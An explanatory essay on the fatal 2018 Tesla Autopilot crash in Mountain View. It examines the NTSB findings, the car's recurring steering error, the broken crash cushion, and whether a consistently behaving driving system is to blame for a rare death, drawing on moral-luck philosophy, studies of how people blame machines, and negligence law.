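# Fatal Crashes of Self-Driving Cars: Whether a System That Behaves Consistently Is to Blame for a Rare Death

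## The Mountain View crash and the terms needed to discuss it

In everyday speech, a self-driving car is a car whose computer steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a journey. Some need a driver to watch the road the whole time, while others can carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. People have died in crashes of such cars since at least 2016, and the deaths have started a dispute that ordinary road deaths mostly do not. A computer tends to respond in much the same way to similar situations, so the steering error that ends in a death may be one the car has made before, when the driver corrected it and hardly anyone else heard of it. The error may be no worse than before, and the death may occur because some other circumstance has changed. People disagree about whether the blame then belongs to the error, to the changed circumstance, or to no one.

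Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, died on 23 March 2018 after his Tesla Model X steered itself out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit an already wrecked crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. Autopilot, Tesla's package of driver-assistance features, was controlling the car. The crash is unusually well documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the car's log and spent almost two years on the case. Its findings are in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

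### The last ten seconds

Huang had dropped his son at preschool and left for Apple's offices in Sunnyvale at 8:59 a.m. By 9:27 he was driving south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane, with the cruise control set to 75 mph in a 65 mph zone. At the interchange with State Route 85, the leftmost lane splits off as an exit, separated from Huang's lane by a gore, the paved triangle that white lines mark out between diverging lanes. Vehicles should not drive in a gore. This one was 630 feet long and about 17.5 feet wide at the far end, where the barrier stood.

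The car's log gives its motion second by second:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to the cushion (feet) | Gap to the car ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 65.7 | 938 | 84 | 1.3° left |
| 6.9 | 64.2 | 654 | 84 | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 560 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 466 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 375 | none detected | 0.3° right |
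| 2.9 | 62.4 | 284 | none detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 190 | none detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 92 | none detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | – | – |

Until about six seconds before impact, the Tesla was following a sedan, less than a second behind it. Then Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. This small input produced a sideways acceleration of about an eighth of gravity, and a second later the wheel was almost straight again. Two seconds after the turn, the car was driving along the gore, roughly centred between its two border lines.

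The sedan had stayed in the carpool lane, so the Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle in front. This type of cruise control keeps a chosen gap behind a slower car and returns to the driver's set speed once the way ahead seems clear. The Tesla began to accelerate from about 62 mph towards 75 mph when it was 375 feet from the point of impact. The forward collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brakes did not engage. Tesla, like most manufacturers, had designed those two features to recognise other vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, tested them only with vehicle-shaped targets and only up to 45 mph.

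Huang neither braked nor steered. The car detects a driver's hands by the slight twisting force they put on the wheel. It detected no hands in the last six seconds, although hands can rest on a wheel without registering. The car hit the cushion at 70.8 mph. The impact tore off its front and spun it into the next lane, where two other cars struck it. The battery caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the flames reached him, but he died in hospital that afternoon.

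Only the car's steering in those seconds was a mistake by the standards of its own design. Speeding up is the right response to an empty lane, and the emergency brakes did not activate because Tesla had not built them to respond to a barrier. The small steering error made these two normally working features part of the danger.

### The earlier swerves

Huang's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered left into this gore many times. NTSB investigators found partial support for this in the log, which recorded two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March, in which Autosteer steered left at what appeared to be the same place. Both times Huang had his hands on the wheel and steered back to the right within two seconds. On 19 March, four days before his death, he texted a friend in Mandarin that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

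The investigators examined only the hour from 9 to 10 a.m. on 15 days. They left out 6 to 12 March, when the car was at a service centre. The log held no satellite positions, so they worked out where the events happened from Huang's route and daily routine, and they accept that they may have missed others. The two swerves they found are good evidence that the error recurred, but not that it happened every time. On the other mornings, either Autopilot got past the fork without trouble or Huang was steering for himself. A camera-based system is sensitive to sunlight, traffic and the position of the car ahead, all of which change from day to day. Autopilot tended to behave consistently here, in the sense of responding in much the same way whenever a similar situation recurred, but it was not certain to do so.

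The tendency persisted after a software update. Tesla numbers its software by year and week of release, and the car was running version 2018.10 when it crashed. That version was installed on 12 March, so an older one must have been steering on 27 February.

Tesla's first public defence counted something else. According to *Tesla defends Autopilot record after feds launch investigation into fatal crash* (2018), the company said that its customers had driven this stretch with Autopilot on about 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident it knew of. That may well be true, and it is a real point in Autopilot's favour. But 27 February and 19 March would both count among the successes. A tally of accidents cannot distinguish a car that holds its lane from a car that leaves it and has an alert driver. (Other drivers had reported similar behaviour too, and whether that made the fault visible in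 advance is a separate matter.)

### What was different on 23 March

Two differences stand out. Huang did not correct the steering, and the cushion in front of the barrier no longer worked.

The NTSB concluded that a game on Huang's work phone had most likely distracted him, since he had a clear view of the barrier for about four seconds and did nothing. A world-building strategy game was the frontmost application at the time, and in the last eleven and a half minutes before the crash the phone transferred about 204 kilobytes a minute, which is typical of online play. The records don't show whether he was holding the phone. His wife said he loved such games but never played while driving.

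According to phone logs, however, the game was also in use between 9 and 10 a.m. on each of the four previous mornings, while Huang was on his way to work with Autopilot on. One of those mornings was 19 March, when he caught the swerve. Playing the game therefore does not by itself distinguish the fatal trip from the harmless ones. The difference on 23 March was that the game and the steering error coincided within the same few seconds.

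The cushion, which engineers call a crash attenuator, collapses like a telescope when a car hits it, so that the car stops over a greater distance and with less force on the people inside. At 10:30 p.m. on 12 March, a man driving a Toyota Prius had already hit the cushion at the same gore at more than 75 mph and crushed it. He was going faster than Huang's car was when it crashed, and he survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of the aorta.

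The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) describes what followed. The California Highway Patrol responded to the Prius crash but did not tell the state transport department, Caltrans, that the cushion no longer worked, although its own policy required it to. Two Caltrans workers found the wrecked cushion eight days later, on 20 March. Their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade, then had to find a replacement cushion while storm patrols took up his crew's shifts. Caltrans installed a new cushion on 26 March, three days after Huang's death.

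Repairs at this spot had been delayed before. The cushion had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in the Caltrans district, and vehicles had hit it at least five times in the three years before Huang did. One of those crashes, in November 2015, was also fatal, and at the time the cushion had been unrepaired for more than 45 days. Another vehicle hit the replacement within two months. Drivers had plainly been making mistakes at this fork without Autopilot, which makes the car's error look less unusual and the danger there easier to foresee.

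The Prius crash was almost a natural experiment because it happened at the same gore, at a higher speed, with a working cushion. NTSB investigators compared the two cars' data recorders and looked at crash tests of the same cushion model. The tests ran at about 60 mph, somewhat slower than Huang's impact, so the faster Prius crash is an important part of the comparison. The investigators concluded that Huang "most likely would have survived" if the cushion had been working.

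A software update was very nearly a third difference. Tesla released it on 14 March and tried 13 times before the crash to send it to Huang's car over the air, but each attempt failed because the car's connection was poor. The update included changes to help the vision system recognise faded lane markings. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the car in its lane, and the NTSB declined to speculate.

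In its formal statement of probable cause, the agency said that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and that the broken cushion contributed to the severity of the injuries. It attributed the cushion's condition to the Highway Patrol's failure to report the damage and to systemic problems in Caltrans's maintenance division.

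### How lane keeping works and how it fails

A lane-keeping system has three jobs: perception, planning and control (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, 2025). In perception, software finds the lane lines in a camera's view of the road. In planning, it works out a path, normally down the middle of the lane. In control, it turns the steering to follow that path, within limits on force and speed that manufacturers set for safety. A system's driving policy is the whole rule by which it turns what it senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers may write this policy by hand, or a computer may learn it from examples.

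Each job can go wrong separately. Wang and colleagues studied over 280 hours of recorded driving from more than 60 car models. On straight, well-marked roads in clear conditions, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane's centre. The failures occurred mostly on sharp curves and where lines were faded or barely stood out from the pavement. On a pale road with white markings, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck was passing on that side, before its driver took over. On sharp bends, the steering limits could stop a car from turning hard enough even when it had detected the lane correctly.

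Forks and merges are hard for a more basic reason. One of the lines the car has been following disappears or bends away, and while some systems carry on correctly, others lose the lane or follow the wrong line. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset behind that study, lists merges and diverges among the places where the systems often leave the lane or switch themselves off. At one merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres to the left and its lane keeping then cut out, while a Ford Mach-E stayed centred through a section where the road divides. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line does not change. If they are right, better planning can make up for weak perception at a fork, but a single clip of each car on two different stretches of road is thin evidence. The recordings were also made mostly since 2024, so they cannot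 establish what Tesla could have built in 2018.

Mountain View looks like an error of perception. The line between Huang's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, where the car turned. The line on the gore's far side, to the left, was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, or had identified the stronger line on the left, or both. If Autosteer mistook that line for the edge of its own lane, the car would have moved left and then settled between the gore's borders, which is roughly the path recorded in the log. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of straight ahead, though investigators who drove the route a few days later in similar light could see the lines easily. The NTSB never established exactly why the car turned, and blamed the limits of the vision software in general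 terms.

Autosteer also gave no alert as it lost the lane. Tesla later said the car had provided "multiple warnings", in a statement reproduced in Fortune's *Tesla blames driver in latest fatal Model X crash* (2018). During the last 19 minutes or so of the drive, when Autopilot was continuously on, the car gave Huang two visual reminders and one audible reminder to hold the wheel. All three came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and they responded to hands off the wheel, not to anything on the road. In traffic like that morning's, a driver could keep his hands off the wheel for up to three minutes before the first reminder appeared.

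Cars on sale still sometimes fail to warn the driver when they can no longer see the lane properly. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how often the lane symbol on the dashboard reports "not detected" when this happens. Nobody outside the manufacturer can observe what the system perceives, so they compared three imperfect signals over 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models: the symbol, the confidence of a separate vision system watching the same road, and the driver's steering. They used a statistical model to estimate how often each signal was right from the pattern of agreement among the three. The symbol reported "not detected" in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. When it failed to do so and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than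 when the symbol and the vision system agreed. The model assumes that the three signals err independently, but glare or rain could confuse both cameras at once. A separate count that does not depend on the model showed that the symbol never reported a problem in half of the longer periods of low confidence.

Tesla changed Autopilot after the crash. By March 2019, the update that had failed to reach Huang's car was running on 99.8% of the company's American fleet. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for a driver whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects an unusual lane line, or when it has neither a valid lane nor a car ahead to follow. It also made the ordinary reminders come sooner at higher speeds, after 60 seconds at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. Another feature sounds a chime and brakes hard when the camera detects that the drivable space ahead is about to end.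 These changes are closely related to what went wrong at Mountain View, but whether they would have saved Huang is unknown. A later repair also does not by itself prove that the earlier design fell below a standard that applied at the time.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, which is a form of driver assistance, does both while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over, a Level 4 system needs no human backup within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person could.

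Autopilot in 2018 was Level 2, so by this classification Huang's car was not self-driving, whatever the public called it. The level matters to blame because it determines who is supposed to notice a mistake, and at Level 2 that is the driver. But SAE's levels only describe how tasks are divided between the driver and the system. Most of the argument over drivers who supervise automation starts from the fact that assigning people a task does not show that they can do it well.

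This division of labour applies only within a system's operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Tesla told owners that Autosteer was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and told them not to use it where markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The software enforced little of this, and a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the car could detect lane markings.

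It is unclear whether Huang was inside the domain. Highway 101 at that point is a divided highway without cross-traffic, the kind of road for which Tesla intended the feature, but one of the lines beside him had faded, a condition Tesla warned against. A commuter on such a road passes from clear lines to faded ones and back within a few hundred feet, at 65 mph. It is hard to see how he could be expected to switch the system off for each patch of worn paint, though Huang knew more than most drivers would because he was familiar with this patch.

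Tesla and the NTSB disagreed about whether a car should enforce the limits of its design domain. Tesla told investigators that such limits were "not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The NTSB replied that a company that relies on drivers to be attentive at all times, and to know where the system works, has built something that will fail through foreseeable misuse. It urged both Tesla and regulators to make the car itself enforce these limits.

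### Cause, fault, defect and blame

People who argue about crashes like this one often confuse four ideas. A cause is something that contributed to the crash. Fault is falling short of a standard. A defect is a product shortcoming serious enough to have legal consequences. Blame is holding someone answerable for a shortfall.

Huang's death had several causes. Without the steering error, he would have stayed in his lane. If he had been watching the road, he would probably have corrected the error, as he had before. If the crash cushion had been working, he would probably have survived. The steering error, his inattention and the broken cushion were each a cause in the sense that the outcome would have been different without it, and finding one does not rule out the others.

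Finding fault requires a standard, and some of the standards that applied at Mountain View were clearer than others. The Highway Patrol had a written duty to report the broken cushion and did not. Caltrans's fault is less clear. Its manual allowed a week for such repairs, and it replaced the cushion six days after its workers found the damage but fourteen days after the Prius destroyed it. Its rules also called for crews to respond immediately to any collision with safety equipment, and they did not. California law forbade Huang to hold and operate a phone while driving, though whether he was holding it remains unknown, and Tesla instructed him to keep his hands on the wheel and his attention on the road. There was almost no standard for the car's steering, because no American regulation specified how well a Level 2 system must follow a faded line or watch its driver. Tesla's conduct is therefore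 the hardest of the four to judge and the most disputed.

The law lets NHTSA act against a safety defect when a vehicle's design or performance poses an "unreasonable risk" of accidents. In 2016 the agency advised that a system may pose such a risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for a distracted driver. Courts hearing claims for damages use their own notion of a design defect, a flaw in the design that every unit shares. The NTSB used a more neutral word, "limitations". Every machine has limitations, and one becomes a defect only if the designers should have removed it or guarded against it, which is a judgement about what can reasonably be asked of them.

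Under its regulations, the NTSB "does not assign fault or blame", and federal law keeps its accident reports out of evidence in suits for damages. Journalists and readers often miss this. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Autopilot feature questioned in deadly South Bay crash, NTSB report says*, a local story from February 2020, said that the agency had yet to determine who was at fault, as though it would eventually do so. The agency's own language encourages this mistake, because phrases such as "failure to report" and "ineffective monitoring" not only describe causes but also imply that somebody should have done better, even if no legal consequence follows.

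Tesla blamed Huang. It said that he knew Autopilot was unreliable at that exact spot and used it there anyway, that he could only have crashed by not paying attention, and that there was no "broken promise" on its part from which moral or legal liability could arise. Tesla was a formal party to the NTSB's investigation when it made the statement, but within a day or so it no longer was. Tesla said it had withdrawn, according to Fortune's *Tesla Autopilot crash investigation timeline* (2018). The NTSB said it had removed Tesla for breaking the terms of the arrangement.

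The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected at once to this reasoning. In Smith (2018), *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, he pointed out that it would excuse a company that sold an outrageously dangerous car with a label admitting the danger. The reasoning would also seem to apply unchanged if the car had hit a pedestrian, who had agreed to nothing. Smith accepted that Huang may well have been inattentive, but argued that drivers' inattention is predictable, so it does not settle whether the manufacturer could reasonably have prevented the crash. This seems right, since one party's blame does not rule out another's. Smith's argument leaves open whether Tesla did fall short, and he did not claim to have shown that it did.

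Huang's family sued both Tesla and Caltrans. Their April 2019 complaint, described in Fortune's *Tesla sued over fatal crash blamed on alleged Autopilot malfunction* (2019), faulted Tesla for neither recalling the car nor warning of the risk, and their lawyer accused the company of "beta testing its Autopilot software on live drivers". Tesla settled in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start. It kept the sum confidential and said that it wanted to "end years of litigation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal crash involving Autopilot software* (2024). Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) reported that this appeared to be the company's first settlement of a case about its driver-assistance software. A settlement is not an admission of fault, so although this is the best-documented crash of its kind and investigators identified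 a probable cause, no court has found anyone at fault.

There are five competing answers to the question of blame. One is that the car's behaviour was at fault every time it steered for the gore, and only bad luck made one of those times fatal. Another is that the driver was to blame, because he had agreed to supervise the system, knew its weakness at that spot and was not watching. People who judge the fleet as a whole reply that if automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers would, a rare death is a sad consequence of a good policy and no ground for blame. Their critics answer that a good average does not excuse a particular failure that the maker could reasonably have prevented. Others argue that there may be nobody who deserves blame, but that the victims must still receive compensation.

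## The view that the car's behaviour is at fault, however unlucky the outcome

Autopilot steered Walter Huang's car towards the same gore on at least three mornings, and he died on one of them. Some people would say that the car's behaviour was at fault on all three, and to the same degree. Their argument goes like this:

1. A manufacturer settles a car's driving policy before the car meets any particular stretch of road.
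2. Whether the policy is faulty depends on the risks it creates, compared with the risks of other policies that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen.
3. Those risks are the same whether or not a given drive ends in a crash.
4. So if the policy was faulty on the morning when someone died, it was just as faulty on the mornings when nobody did.

If Autopilot's policy was faulty, the mornings when it caused no harm do not excuse it, but this argument does not show that the policy was faulty. A car cannot be held responsible for its faults, so any blame must fall on the people who designed, tested and released the policy.

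A person who drifts towards a barrier at 65 mph has a second or two to react, and other people make allowances for that, whereas a manufacturer has months to decide how its cars will drive. Kauppinen, following the philosophers Nyholm and Smids, points out in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that the people who program a car make their choices in advance and as general rules. Tesla's engineers chose a way of finding lanes, a set of tests and a release date. None of them decided that a car should steer into a gore in Mountain View, but the swerve followed from those choices, on a road they may never have thought about.

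Consistent behaviour makes the third step plausible. A Tesla owner testing a later system for city streets told the Prindle Institute's *Driving with the Machine* that "it messes up in the same spots". He found this reassuring because he knew when to take over. But it also means that the danger is present every time the car passes one of those spots, even when he is ready for it. At Mountain View the risk was only roughly constant, since the error was intermittent and Tesla updated the software between the two recorded swerves.

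### Moral luck

Moral philosophers have long debated the claim that a harmless outcome does not lessen a fault. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. A child runs into the road, the driver cannot stop in time, and the child dies. Another driver, just as careless, might finish the same route without meeting anyone. Most people would blame the first driver far more, and he would blame himself far more, though neither driver could control where the child was.

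This reaction conflicts with something else most people believe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle: we may judge people morally only for what depends on factors they control. So we should not judge two people differently when they differ only in things they don't control. Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for cases in which we seem to judge them differently anyway, and he expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction in terms. The two truck drivers are a case of outcome luck, which is luck in how things turn out.

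The principle supports the argument when applied to Mountain View. Tesla did not control whether the Highway Patrol reported a crushed cushion, or whether Huang looked up in time. If those were the only differences between 19 March, when he corrected the swerve, and 23 March, Tesla deserves the same judgement for both mornings. But the principle applies equally to everyone else involved. If Huang was as distracted on other mornings as on his last one, he was no more to blame on the day he died, and the officers' failure to report the cushion was no worse because a second car happened to hit it.

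Several philosophers think that outcomes change what people deserve. Nagel observes that someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as he rushes back upstairs, that he has done something terrible if the baby has drowned and has only been careless if it has not. Since he knows this before he learns the result, it is hard to dismiss the difference as mere shock. Michael Moore argues that we resent people more when they cause harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, and that the best explanation is that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. He also thinks that "luck" in ordinary speech means something freakish. A gunman who hits his target has not been unlucky just because no gust of wind deflected the bullet. By the same reasoning, a death at a busy fork where cars keep steering the wrong way is hardly a freak event.

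Another worry is where the Control Principle stops. People do not choose the upbringing and circumstances that their intentions depend on, and Tesla's engineers did not choose their talents. Nagel thought that if we applied the principle strictly, almost nothing would be left to judge, and he offered no solution. Hartman accepts in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that luck in results, circumstances and character can all affect how blameworthy a person is.

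Opponents of moral luck keep the principle and try to explain why the fatal case still feels worse. On Michael Zimmerman's view, a person can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. The driver who kills the child is responsible for one more thing, a death, but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) treats the driver's greater distress as a virtue, a willingness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. Williams called a related feeling "agent-regret" and thought that even a blameless driver would and should have it. Others suggest that we use the outcome as a clue to how careless the drivers were because we cannot see into their minds.

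*The case against moral luck* (Enoch and Marmor, 2007) begins with a similar contrast, between reckless driving and reckless driving that kills. In later work, Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach's choice of player for the last shot. We can assess the choice from the odds at the time, whether or not the ball goes in, and that assessment is a better guide to the coach's future decisions than the score.

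These arguments seem stronger for software than for people. A driver's carelessness is hidden, so the outcome may be useful evidence of it, but engineers can examine a car's behaviour directly by replaying its log and running the same software thousands of times. The prediction argument is also stronger, since the same policy will keep steering every car that has it. The death still matters because it affects what the company owes the family and may be the reason anyone investigates.

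### Whether people judge the conduct or the outcome

Moore's argument relies on how people react, which psychologists have tested. Kneer and Machery, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, used pairs of stories that differed only in the outcome. Participants who compared the two agents tended to call them equally blameworthy. When each participant saw only one story, those who read the harmful version assigned more blame, but almost entirely because they also thought the agent had been more negligent, which they seem to have inferred from the harm.

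People may judge machines differently from humans. In a 2021 article for the World Economic Forum, César Hidalgo describes a study of more than 6,000 Americans, half of whom read about actions by people and half about the same actions by machines. In one story, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and runs over a pedestrian. People rated this as more harmful and more immoral when the car was driving itself. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, Hidalgo reports a statistical model of how wrong people found each action. Wrongness rose almost entirely with the harm done when a machine acted, but with harm multiplied by perceived intention when a human did. The pattern for humans is close to Nagel's remark that blame for negligence seems to follow the product of the fault and the seriousness of the result.

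In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues kept the manoeuvre nominally the same and varied the outcome. They gave 206 people in Britain six traffic scenarios, each with three endings: a near miss, a crash without injury and a crash with injury. In one scenario, a child runs out between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Half the participants read that the driver was an automated system and half that it was an experienced human, each with an "impeccable safety record".

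The outcome mattered much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. *The Blame Game*, a short report on this experiment by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, gives an effect size of 0.40 for severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.015 for the type of driver. Participants blamed the automated system more than the human only when the manoeuvre ended in a crash. This held in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where passengers who had just got off a bus were crossing in front of it, participants blamed the human driver more.

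Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to anticipate danger from clues, such as a pedestrian facing the road and looking both ways, and expect a machine to react faster when there are none. A second experiment, with 200 people, supported this. Participants blamed the human more when the clues were strong and the machine more when they were weak, though the effect was small.

People may not judge cars only by results. A swerve that misses both the child and the parked car is arguably better than one that misses the child but hits the parked car, so the conduct was not quite identical. Participants also rated how much to blame the driver "for the incident", and, as in Zimmerman's distinction, there is less of an incident to blame anyone for after a near miss. Other studies also suggest that people consider more than the outcome. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who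 is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, asked 396 people about cars hitting pedestrians and found that severity made no difference to blame across the types of vehicle, though the government received more blame for severe crashes. Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that 198 participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes but blamed both less when the situation was complex, which people who cared only about the result would not have done.

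If people do tend to judge machines by outcomes, they will often overlook a bad policy that has not killed anyone yet and judge a good policy too harshly after an unlucky crash. Tesla's defence that cars had driven the Mountain View stretch 85,000 times without a known accident makes it easier to overlook a bad policy.

### From one drive to a whole fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of this luck remains when many cars share a policy. Suppose that a lane-keeping system steers wrongly on 1 pass in 10 at a certain fork, that drivers miss the error 1 time in 1,000, and that the crash cushion is out of service 1 day in 20. Suppose also that the three are independent, and that a missed error kills the driver whenever the cushion is out of service but never otherwise. The chance of a death on one pass is then

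1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000, or 5 in a million.

With 1,000 such cars a day, there is one death every 200 days on average. In those 200 days the cars steer wrongly 20,000 times. Drivers correct all but 20 of these errors. A working cushion saves 19 of the 20 drivers who don't, and one dies.

| Change (illustrative) | Wrong steers per day | Average time between crashes | Average time between deaths |
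|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 days | 200 days |
| Half as many steering errors | 50 | 20 days | 400 days |
| Drivers miss half as many errors | 100 | 20 days | 400 days |
| Cushion out of service half as often | 100 | 10 days | 400 days |
| All three | 50 | 40 days | 1,600 days |

Halving any one factor halves the deaths, so blaming the steering in particular requires a further argument about who should have reduced which risk. The changes have different wider effects, however. Repairing the cushion faster prevents deaths at this fork but leaves drivers with just as many errors to correct and just as many crashes, while better steering software helps at every similar fork.

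In practice, a broken cushion stays broken for days, so deaths would cluster. In this example, one would occur every 10 days during an outage and none the rest of the time. Drivers may also pay less attention to a system that rarely makes mistakes, in which case halving the errors would save fewer lives than the table implies.

A commuter who passes the fork 250 times a year has about a 1 in 800 chance of dying there each year. He could drive past it for his whole career and reasonably think the car was fine. The company, however, can expect about 1.8 deaths a year from 1,000 cars a day, with about an 84% chance of at least one. If there are 100 such forks, it can expect about 180 deaths a year, and the annual total will usually be within 15% of that. The company cannot know who will die, but if it knows the three factors, it has a good idea how many people will, so very little of the total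 is luck from its point of view.

Careless human drivers also cause a fairly steady number of deaths, but no one person chose how all of them drive. A company that copies one policy into every car comes much closer to making that choice. Copying also has advantages. In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, Brad Templeton, who once worked on Google's self-driving car project, points out that a software update can spread a lesson from a small fleet to millions of cars, whereas every new teenage driver has to learn from the beginning.

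### When a risk amounts to fault

All driving puts other people at some risk, so creating a risk cannot be enough for fault. Templeton thinks it is wrong to expose others to an unacceptably high risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and he notes that most speeding tickets go to drivers who have harmed nobody. He puts the average risk on American roads at about 0.013 deaths per million miles driven. At that rate, passing the imaginary fork once is as dangerous as about 385 miles of ordinary driving. Most people would probably find that risk unacceptable if the maker could cheaply avoid it.

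American negligence law has a formula for weighing a risk against the burden of avoiding it. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

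Suppose better lane detection would halve the steering errors at the imaginary fork, saving about 0.9 lives a year. At $10 million a life, a round number somewhat below those American agencies use, the benefit is about $9 million a year. By Hand's formula, a company that could have made the improvement for $2 million a year was negligent, but one that would have had to spend $50 million was not, at least if this were the only fork that mattered. The burden also includes side effects, such as a more cautious system braking for shadows.

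Every term in the formula describes the situation before the accident. L is the loss that might occur, so the company was equally negligent on the days when nothing happened. But only people who have suffered harm can win damages for negligence, so a negligent company that has been lucky pays nothing. This looks like moral luck written into law, though a more modest explanation is that damages exist to compensate for losses. NHTSA's power to act against an unreasonable risk is closer to the moral argument, because the agency does not have to wait for a death.

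In product liability cases, courts judge the product more than the company's conduct. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. States differ in which test they use. California has allowed either since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), though its courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience.

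The two tests could lead to different conclusions about the swerve at Mountain View. An ordinary buyer presumably does not expect a car to steer itself towards a barrier on a sunny morning. But Tesla warned owners about faded lane markings, and buyers will be less surprised by such errors as they become more widely known. It would be odd to consider a car less defective because more people knew about its faults. The risk-utility test avoids this problem, but the plaintiff usually has to identify a better design. An immediate alert when the car loses the lane is an obvious candidate. Tesla added one within three months of the crash, which suggests it was technically possible, though not necessarily that Tesla should have thought of it sooner.

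The qualification about what a company should have thought of introduces foreseeability, which changes the argument's second step. A policy might create a serious risk that no reasonable amount of testing would have uncovered. People should replace such a policy once they discover the risk, but its makers were not at fault for releasing it. Fault therefore depends on the risks the makers knew about or should have discovered. Kauppinen similarly holds that a person is morally responsible for creating a dangerous situation only if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that there was a non-negligible risk, and could have done something else without undue burden. Whether a risk is negligible depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability, so even a small chance of a death may not be negligible.

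With this change, fault can grow while the software stays the same. A company might be blameless when it releases a policy but at fault for keeping it in use after a hundred drivers have complained, because even harmless swerves count as warnings. The company does not have to foresee the details of a crash to be at fault. Tesla could not have known that a Prius would crush a particular cushion on 12 March, but everyone who builds cars knows that drivers sometimes look away and that roadside equipment is sometimes broken. Evidence would have to establish how much Tesla knew about the swerve itself.

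### Deliberate choices that no single crash reveals

The swerve at Mountain View was a mistake, but some small steering choices are deliberate. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist has to choose a position in its lane. If it keeps farther from the truck, its passengers are safer and the cyclist is in more danger. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe a Google patent that covers such adjustments. A car might move away from a large vehicle on one side even if this brings it closer to a small one on the other, or leave more room for vulnerable road users.

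Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars driving in the middle of the lane have five fatal collisions in every 100 million such passes, killing four of their own passengers and one cyclist. If the cars move slightly towards the cyclist, they kill one passenger and three cyclists. Total deaths fall from five to four, but three times as many cyclists die. Investigators would report a gust of wind or a wobbling bicycle in each crash, but not the decision about lane position. The effect of that decision would be visible only in a comparison across the whole fleet, which is a strong reason to judge the policy itself rather than its individual crashes.

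Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan call this the "statistical trolley" problem. In the original trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and knows exactly who will die. A car's designers know only that their rule will shift some deaths from one group to another. The engineer Noah Goodall has likewise argued for treating the ethics of automated driving as risk management instead of a series of trolley dilemmas.

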